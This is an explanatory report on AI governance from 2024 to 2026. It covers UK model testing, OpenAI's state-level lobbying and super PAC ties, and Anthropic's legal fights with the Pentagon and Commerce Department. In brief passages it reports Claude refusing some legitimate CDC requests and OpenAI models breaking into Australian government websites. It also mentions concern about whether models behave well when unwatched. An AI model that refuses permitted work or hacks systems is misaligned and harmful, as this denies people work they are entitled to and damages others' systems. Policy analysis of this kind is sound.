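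On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The institute's test of GPT-6 Astra would be consistent with that policy if the Americans had finished their own testing first. In 2024 the two governments had tested Claude side by side. Testing in turn takes longer. In the hypothetical schedule above, two three-week tests would use up all six weeks before release.

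In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) cites an October 11 report in The Telegraph that Narayan lobbied behind the scenes and the White House restored access. The interruption had lasted 17 days. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models. They suggest that it rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms. Other countries' institutes already use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect. Relying less on early access would make the institute less vulnerable to Washington, but Britain would also know less about the models most likely to surprise it.

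The institute's latest results show what it would lose. It spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the public version could do the same to a real company. The institute still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it suspected the model could do more than the test revealed.

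Its researchers now plan to run the test on other companies' models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He hopes for a global agreement, but President Trump wants American developers largely to regulate themselves.

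## OpenAI's global affairs team turns to political campaigning

The British officials OpenAI dealt with mostly wanted to test its models, while American state legislators were writing rules it would have to obey. From 2024, OpenAI increasingly treated those legislators as a political campaign treats allies and opponents. The change coincided with the rise of Chris Lehane, who took over the policy team from Anna Makanju in August 2024.

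Lehane came from politics. He advised Sam Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and joined the company the next year as vice president of public works. In the 1990s he had handled scandals for the Clinton White House, and he later co-wrote a book on damage control whose ten commandments include "Respond with Overwhelming Force". At Airbnb he mobilized hosts and customers against a San Francisco ballot measure on short-term rentals, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. He then helped the cryptocurrency industry build Fairshake, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Fairshake helped defeat critics of the industry in 2024.

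### How a campaign differs from a briefing

Makanju's staff mostly talked to the people writing the rules, giving them information in the hope of changing their decisions. Lehane's staff could also campaign, appealing past those people to a governor or to voters. In a campaign, the company starts from the decision it wants, then works out who can make it, who will resist, and what each of them has to gain or lose.

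In a talk at Amherst College, Lehane said that when critics attack, you should publicize their motives and make sure they pay "some type of price". When his interviewer suggested, "You fight back and you make it hurt," Lehane agreed, Lapowsky reports.

OpenAI's campaigning over a California ballot measure ended in a coalition with Common Sense Media, James Steyer's children's advocacy group. In the fall of 2025 the group proposed an initiative on AI and child safety. Months later OpenAI proposed a rival measure that required less of companies, which Common Sense called a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". The rival measure gave OpenAI much more to bargain with. Facing an expensive fight that would have confused voters, the two sides agreed by early 2026 on a joint measure with age checks and other safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said Lehane had led the decision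 to file a competing measure out of urgency about protecting children, and that the joint version was "exactly what we set out to achieve". Steyer later praised Lehane but would not say whether he still thought the original move was cynical. Other child safety groups have criticized the joint measure.

### SB 1047 divides the labs and OpenAI's own staff

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

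The bill was in one respect less strict than what Altman had asked of Congress 15 months earlier, because it did not require a license to release a model. OpenAI opposed it anyway. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in a public letter that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive companies and engineers out of California. OpenAI also reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices while it pressed Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. It would not comment on the offices, but told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before Lehane took the policy job. He took that job in the same month as Kwon's letter, so the episode is better evidence of the leadership's views than of his.

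Some longtime employees were surprised because they thought the bill was fairly mild. In early September, a group of them signed an open letter urging Newsom to approve it. Kwon had told staff that they were free to sign. Still, a former employee described the policy team as "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported".

Anthropic took a position in between. In July 2024 it asked for changes that would weaken the bill, including dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted much of what it asked for. In August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI wanted Newsom to reject the bill.

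Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Google, Meta, many investors and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so the veto can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

### SB 53 and the subpoenas

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which left out the parts of his earlier bill that companies had fought hardest. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it.

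Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit that had supported the bill, wrote that he laughed out loud at this. A sheriff's deputy had already come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI.

The subpoena came out of a separate dispute, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. Musk objected to OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing it. OpenAI subpoenaed the leaders of several nonprofits that opposed the plan, and asked Calvin for all documents about his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53.

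OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk, its opponent in a lawsuit, was behind a seemingly independent critic, and Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". Calvin denied that Musk was funding Encode. It had received money from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had once donated. (The institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, where Lapowsky's article appeared.) But the request also covered a state bill that had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure, and a tiny organization has to spend time and legal fees on a subpoena even if it has nothing to hand over. Calvin called it "the most stressful period of my professional life". Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that it didn't seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

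OpenAI says its lawyers, not Lehane, decide what documents to demand. It said the same about the lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide, in which it asked the family for the memorial service's guest list. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, thought the requests resembled a political campaign's research on an opponent, but he had no evidence that Lehane was involved. Critics often attribute OpenAI's aggressive actions to Lehane, but in these two cases they have little evidence beyond that resemblance.

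### New York changes its law to match California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee, was its lead sponsor in the Assembly. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and fined them up to $30 million for repeat offenses. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried publicly that its wording was broad enough to hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position at the time.

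Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December only after getting it rewritten to resemble California's SB 53, with a maximum fine of $3 million. The rewritten law also dropped a requirement for independent audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this followed months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. New York kept some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Lehane wrote that regulating AI was "a game of chess, not checkers" and praised Hochul for bringing the two states' laws into line.

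Lehane and Calvin agree that OpenAI shaped the New York and California laws largely through the governors. Lehane told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, that many bills move through a legislature but "the governor's offices end up being where the proverbial buck stops". He thought Newsom and Hochul were especially sensitive to the risk that a strict law would cost their states some of the AI economy. Both men have reasons to exaggerate OpenAI's influence, Lehane to claim credit as a lobbyist and Calvin to assign blame as a campaigner. Newsom's spokesperson called any suggestion that one company had engineered his decisions false and "a slap in the face" to those who had worked on the laws.

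### Illinois and "reverse federalism"

Lehane's plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", is to get large states to pass matching AI laws that together act as a national standard. The first choice was a federal law overriding state rules on AI. It was on a list of OpenAI's priorities that he discussed with the White House in March 2025, and the industry spent nearly a year asking Congress for it.

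Lehane's reasoning is roughly that Congress is deadlocked and that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the only question was what rules they would write. A developer that sells the same model everywhere will find it easiest to meet one set of rules, and other states can copy a template that the big ones already use. Lehane told Politico that he had modeled this approach on data privacy, where lobbyists got nearly identical laws passed in many states while Congress never passed a federal one. Privacy advocates consider those laws too favorable to the industry, especially because most people couldn't sue under them.

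OpenAI first acted in Illinois in April 2026, when it backed SB 3444. The bill would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes, including those involving chemical or biological weapons, if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior said that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when it does something highly dangerous. Anthropic's head of state relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

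Within weeks both companies were backing a third bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its two predecessors. All three laws apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only the Illinois law requires an annual independent audit. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and published frameworks are not due until 2028.

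| Bill | What it would do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, shutdown ability, audits, lawsuits after a catastrophe | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favorable | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Sought changes, later claimed to have improved it | Endorsed | Signed, September 2025 |
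| RAISE Act, New York | At first a ban on unreasonably risky releases, later much like SB 53 | Wanted it to match California's law | Had doubts, welcomed the final law | Signed after a rewrite, December 2025 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Limits on liability for catastrophes | Backed | Opposed | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
| SB 315, Illinois | Much like SB 53, plus annual audits | Endorsed | Endorsed | Signed, July 2026 |

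Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed a bill that required them. He told Politico that the company's earlier moves in the states had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", whereas this looked like a deliberate reset. The endorsement also broke with much of the industry. Other technology lobbies, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, fought the audits, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards yet.

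The audit is also less demanding than it sounds. It checks whether a company follows its own published framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could promise to do four things, do all four, and still release something dangerous (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The penalties are also small. OpenAI expects annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*. At that rate, it would take in $3 million, the maximum fine for a repeat violation, in about 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $2.1 billion.

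Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so Lehane can fairly claim that their laws set a national standard in practice. That standard will last only as long as no large state goes further, and legislators in a strict state may treat SB 315 as a starting point. All three states are also Democratic, and Lehane expects laws in Republican states to put more weight on children's safety.

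### Leading the Future and the money on the other side

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. Other backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The network wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. According to Lapowsky, its founders created it with input from Lehane and modeled it on Fairshake.

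Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network announced its opposition more than a year before the midterm elections, and Bores thought it had done so early "to try to scare anyone else from taking action". The network's spending supports his view. It eventually spent about $8 million against him, enough for months of attack ads that the other 212 members of New York's legislature would hear about, whereas dividing the money among all 213 would have put only about $38,000 against each, too little to scare most of them. The ads accused Bores of enabling deportations through his old job at Palantir, although Lonsdale was paying for some of them. Bores says he left Palantir because of its contract with the immigration agency.

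In February 2026 Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to a network that backs candidates who favor safety rules. WYSU (2026) quoted its stated purpose of opposing federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what its rival spent against him.

Although his side was better funded, he lost the June primary by just over 4,000 votes to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed. In a race that close, either the $8 million or Nadler's endorsement could have made the difference.

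| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lighter rules, set nationally | Stricter rules, with states free to act until there are federal safeguards |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The results, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, on whom the network and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million. Public First chose harder races and helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who led work on Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future kept one author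 of a state AI law out of Congress, but Wiener and Rutinel both won seats in November.

Voters may have mattered more than either network. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Pro-industry super PACs were already changing tactics before the vote because of the backlash, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Brockman pulled out of giving another $25 million in September, The New York Times reported.

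In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations". It also said that no outside political group spoke for the company.

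The Revolving Door Project thinks the statement contradicts The Wall Street Journal's reporting that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. The Brockmans had also provided $25 million, about a third of the network's money by the group's count. The accounts can all be true, because the statement allows employees to advise political groups on their own time, and The Information has reported that Lehane gives Leading the Future "informal advice". But a company whose chief lobbyist advises the network can't easily claim to know nothing about its operations. State legislators deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill are also unlikely to care whether OpenAI's president donated personally or on the company's behalf.

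Anthropic's donation was more open, since the company made it in its own name and announced it, but it raises the same worry about regulatory capture. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of trying to influence regulation by warning legislators about danger. Paying to elect people who favor the rules a lab prefers is a much more direct way to influence regulation.

Lehane has since turned to the 2028 presidential election. Days before the midterms, Politico obtained a memo he had sent to about six possible candidates. He urged them to find a third way between letting AI develop without limits and leaving it in the hands of a "self-appointed elite" (DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, a Romanian account of Politico's report). He compared backing a halt to data center construction with voting for the Iraq war in 2002, a vote that later damaged several Democrats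 who ran for president. In an essay published on November 4, he called for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute asked why anyone should trust this from a company that had opposed SB 1047, which also required a way to shut models down (Jolyen (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*).

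### The policy organization in 2026

Lehane is now chief global affairs officer. Ann O'Leary joined in January 2026 as vice president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). She had been Newsom's chief of staff and a policy adviser on Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, useful experience for a strategy that depends on governors.

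Below them, a policy development and operations team follows proposed laws around the world and coordinates what an OpenAI job advertisement calls "policy campaigns across regions". Regional leads deal with the states. Of the three people hired in September, Jessica Schumer, a daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, covers the Southeast, where Lehane's Democratic background is least helpful. Thomas MacLellan handles state policy on cyber defense. Axios reported that Lehane was leading this expansion as bipartisan efforts to regulate AI grew. Sanghyun Lee, who ran Asia-Pacific policy from Singapore, was leaving after six months, while regulators in the region looked into OpenAI models that had broken into Australian government websites.

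One policy team is outside Lehane's department. Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined on July 6 to lead a small group called Strategic Futures. The group reports to Kwon and works on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, the labor market and relations between labs and governments (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*). Ball had often criticized the industry and the government in his newsletter. He called AI governance up to early 2026 "easy mode" and expected "more politics and higher stakes" from then on.

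This is close to David Robinson's policy planning job in 2023. Placing the team under Kwon may keep the next campaign from shaping its thinking. But Kwon also wrote the letter against SB 1047 and defended the subpoenas, so Ball's team is hardly insulated from OpenAI's political fights.

### Researchers who left

Miles Brundage's resignation in October 2024 is the best-documented case of strain between research and advocacy. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* lists what his teams achieved in six years, including starting OpenAI's external red-teaming program and leading the first several system cards, its reports on new models' risks. Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to review what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules on it. But he said that, with the company attracting so much attention, the review had become too restrictive for the subjects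 he cared about. He also wanted to be independent, though he still spoke well of much of OpenAI's work.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, made a sharper criticism when he left OpenAI. According to a December 2025 WIRED report that Lapowsky cites, his farewell message said the economic research team was being stifled and was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. At least one other researcher had also left. Cunningham did not comment for Lapowsky's article, so the public has no examples of studies that OpenAI blocked or changed to support his accusation.

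Bourgeois defended the team's "rigorous analysis" and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former chief economist of the Commerce Department, to lead OpenAI's economic work. She said Lehane's view was that "pointing out challenges isn't enough" and that the company should also bring solutions. That is sensible advice for a policy team, but applying it to researchers could lead to what Cunningham feared even if no one suppressed a paper. An economist who finds that AI is displacing young workers may have no remedy to offer, and under such a rule would have to hold back the finding until someone did.

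The former employee who compared the policy team to a bulldog said Lehane's growing influence was part of why some safety-minded colleagues left. Other causes in the same period included the crisis over Altman's firing and the restructuring, and one anonymous account isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* confirms that the Robinson who resigned in early October 2026 is the one who ran policy planning and told the Financial Times in 2024 that nobody could pick up the phone. It says he later led the Safety Systems team, but it also names Johannes Heidecke as that team's head. Robinson describes his role more narrowly, saying he led the writing of the safety reports that came out with each major launch.

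His reasons, which he gave in an essay for The Atlantic, concerned safety rather than lobbying. He wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without the care such systems needed, and that its approach to safety started from "unimpeded optimism" about fixing problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, and he wanted new science to show that models behave well when nobody is watching before anyone builds much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring its models earlier in training, and pausing training or holding models back when necessary (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

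Robinson has since gone further, arguing in an interview with Ezra Klein that government must regulate advanced AI in something like the way it regulates nuclear power and aviation, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. In both industries, a regulator must approve a design before it goes into service. That is close to the licensing requirement Altman requested in 2023, in the same month that Robinson joined OpenAI.

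## Anthropic's 2026 disputes with the US government

In 2026 US officials twice acted against Anthropic using powers they already had, or believed they had, whereas OpenAI's campaigners had worked on laws not yet passed. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February, and the Commerce Department restricted its two newest models in June, three days after their release. Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than OpenAI that year, and its policy staff had long experience briefing officials, but they could not prevent either order.

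### The quarrel with David Sacks

Anthropic was on poor terms with the Trump administration well before these disputes. Early in 2025, it annoyed the president's AI staff by hiring former Biden officials. On October 14, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused it of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

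In the same post, Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. This charge is easier to check than one about motives, and it doesn't fit the record well. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a month earlier, but it had also got SB 1047 weakened, and Clark had criticized New York's RAISE Act on the same grounds as Sacks, harm to smaller companies.

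Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Dario Amodei then published a statement describing the company's work with the government and its support for a national standard. Amodei also aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support was unlikely to help Anthropic with the Trump White House.

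### Two limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes most of the facts in it.

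Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military users than for ordinary customers. Military users could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

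In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how Claude could be used and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

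Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law predated AI, so the government could legally use AI to learn far more about Americans than legislators had foreseen. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. Hegseth answered that no supplier should hold a veto over the military. That is a reasonable position for a buyer, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch suppliers and offered several times to help it do so.

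On February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, then Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and everyone connected with the military, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

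Amodei wrote publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

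Agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, and the federal personnel office cut off Claude that day. Internal instructions at the State Department were to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about their association with it, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

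OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for backing AI regulation. The Information published the memo on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, had emailed Amodei a new draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but the two never signed it.

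### The case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk

Hegseth cited a supply chain law that Congress wrote to protect military systems from tampering. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system, or otherwise subvert it, to spy on it or disrupt it. The Pentagon wrote its 2012 guidance with foreign spies and terrorists in mind.

Michael justified the label in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced it. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after handing it over, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government could not rebut this evidence, and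 its lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

Michael had better evidence of a smaller problem, the process for getting exceptions to Anthropic's limits. He said the company's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if they needed one. No commander would want to make that call during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a particular operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

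In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of something essential. That is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but it does little to justify requiring a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its payroll office, as Hegseth's announcement did.

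### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had applied the label under two separate laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Military procurement law, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the ban and the label | April 8: left the label in place during the case |
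| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Practical effect | Contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic, and the agencies that cut it off may not carry out Trump's order | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defense work |

Lin decided the San Francisco case mainly on free speech grounds. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had not spoken.

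The government's case before Lin failed, largely because of its own records. The Pentagon had accepted tighter restrictions for two years while praising the company, and its private emails with Amodei stayed respectful. No one raised a supply chain risk until the press had reported the dispute. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

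She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose its suppliers. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it fully enough.

The Washington judges were considering a different law and gave the Pentagon more deference. In April they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun the day after Trump's order.

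In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, so he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add one that blocked work the contract allowed. Katsas said the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the two laws differ. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

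The judges therefore disagreed about whether a supplier can subvert a system by openly refusing to let it do something. An episode from 2025 gives the majority some support, because it shows that a safeguard can get in the way of legitimate government work. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. But the refusals were visible and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, so the episode does not look much like sabotage.

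Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

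Michael was still calling Anthropic a risk on November 20, the day after its shares began trading. He told CNBC that it was "definitely" one because its terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record describes narrower limits, with Anthropic insisting by the end of the talks only on those covering surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michael's interviewer noted that the company had gone public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Investors evidently didn't think that losing the Pentagon as a customer would ruin Anthropic, though they were buying shares while Lin's ruling protected its other business.

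### Eighteen days in June

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout the Pentagon dispute. In April the company briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos, a model very good at finding software flaws. That month Amodei also held talks at the White House that Anthropic called constructive. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. By June, Anthropic had reason to think relations were improving.

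On June 2 Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary process for labs and the government to cooperate on the release of frontier models, including review before release. The order also praised the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, but the Commerce Department used compulsion ten days later.

| Date | What happened |
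|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump issues the executive order on voluntary cooperation |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for any foreign person to use either model, and Anthropic shuts both off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
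| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The letter of June 12 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports, and was signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies selling to China. This one covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States.

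CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans on short notice, so it cut off everyone. The shutdown gave American customers a reason to complain to the government too, whether or not the company intended it.

Anthropic's representatives spent much of June in and out of Washington, arguing the company's case to officials, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick addressed the letter ending the controls to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, rather than to Heck or anyone else in policy (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). This is weak evidence of who persuaded officials, but it is more consistent with a negotiation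 about security testing than one about politics.

The public knows only part of what Anthropic agreed to. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, deal with them before others found them, and cooperate with the government on a protocol. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). These promises sound about as loose as the White House commitments of 2023, but Anthropic has a much stronger reason to keep them because its best product has just been off the market for more than two weeks.

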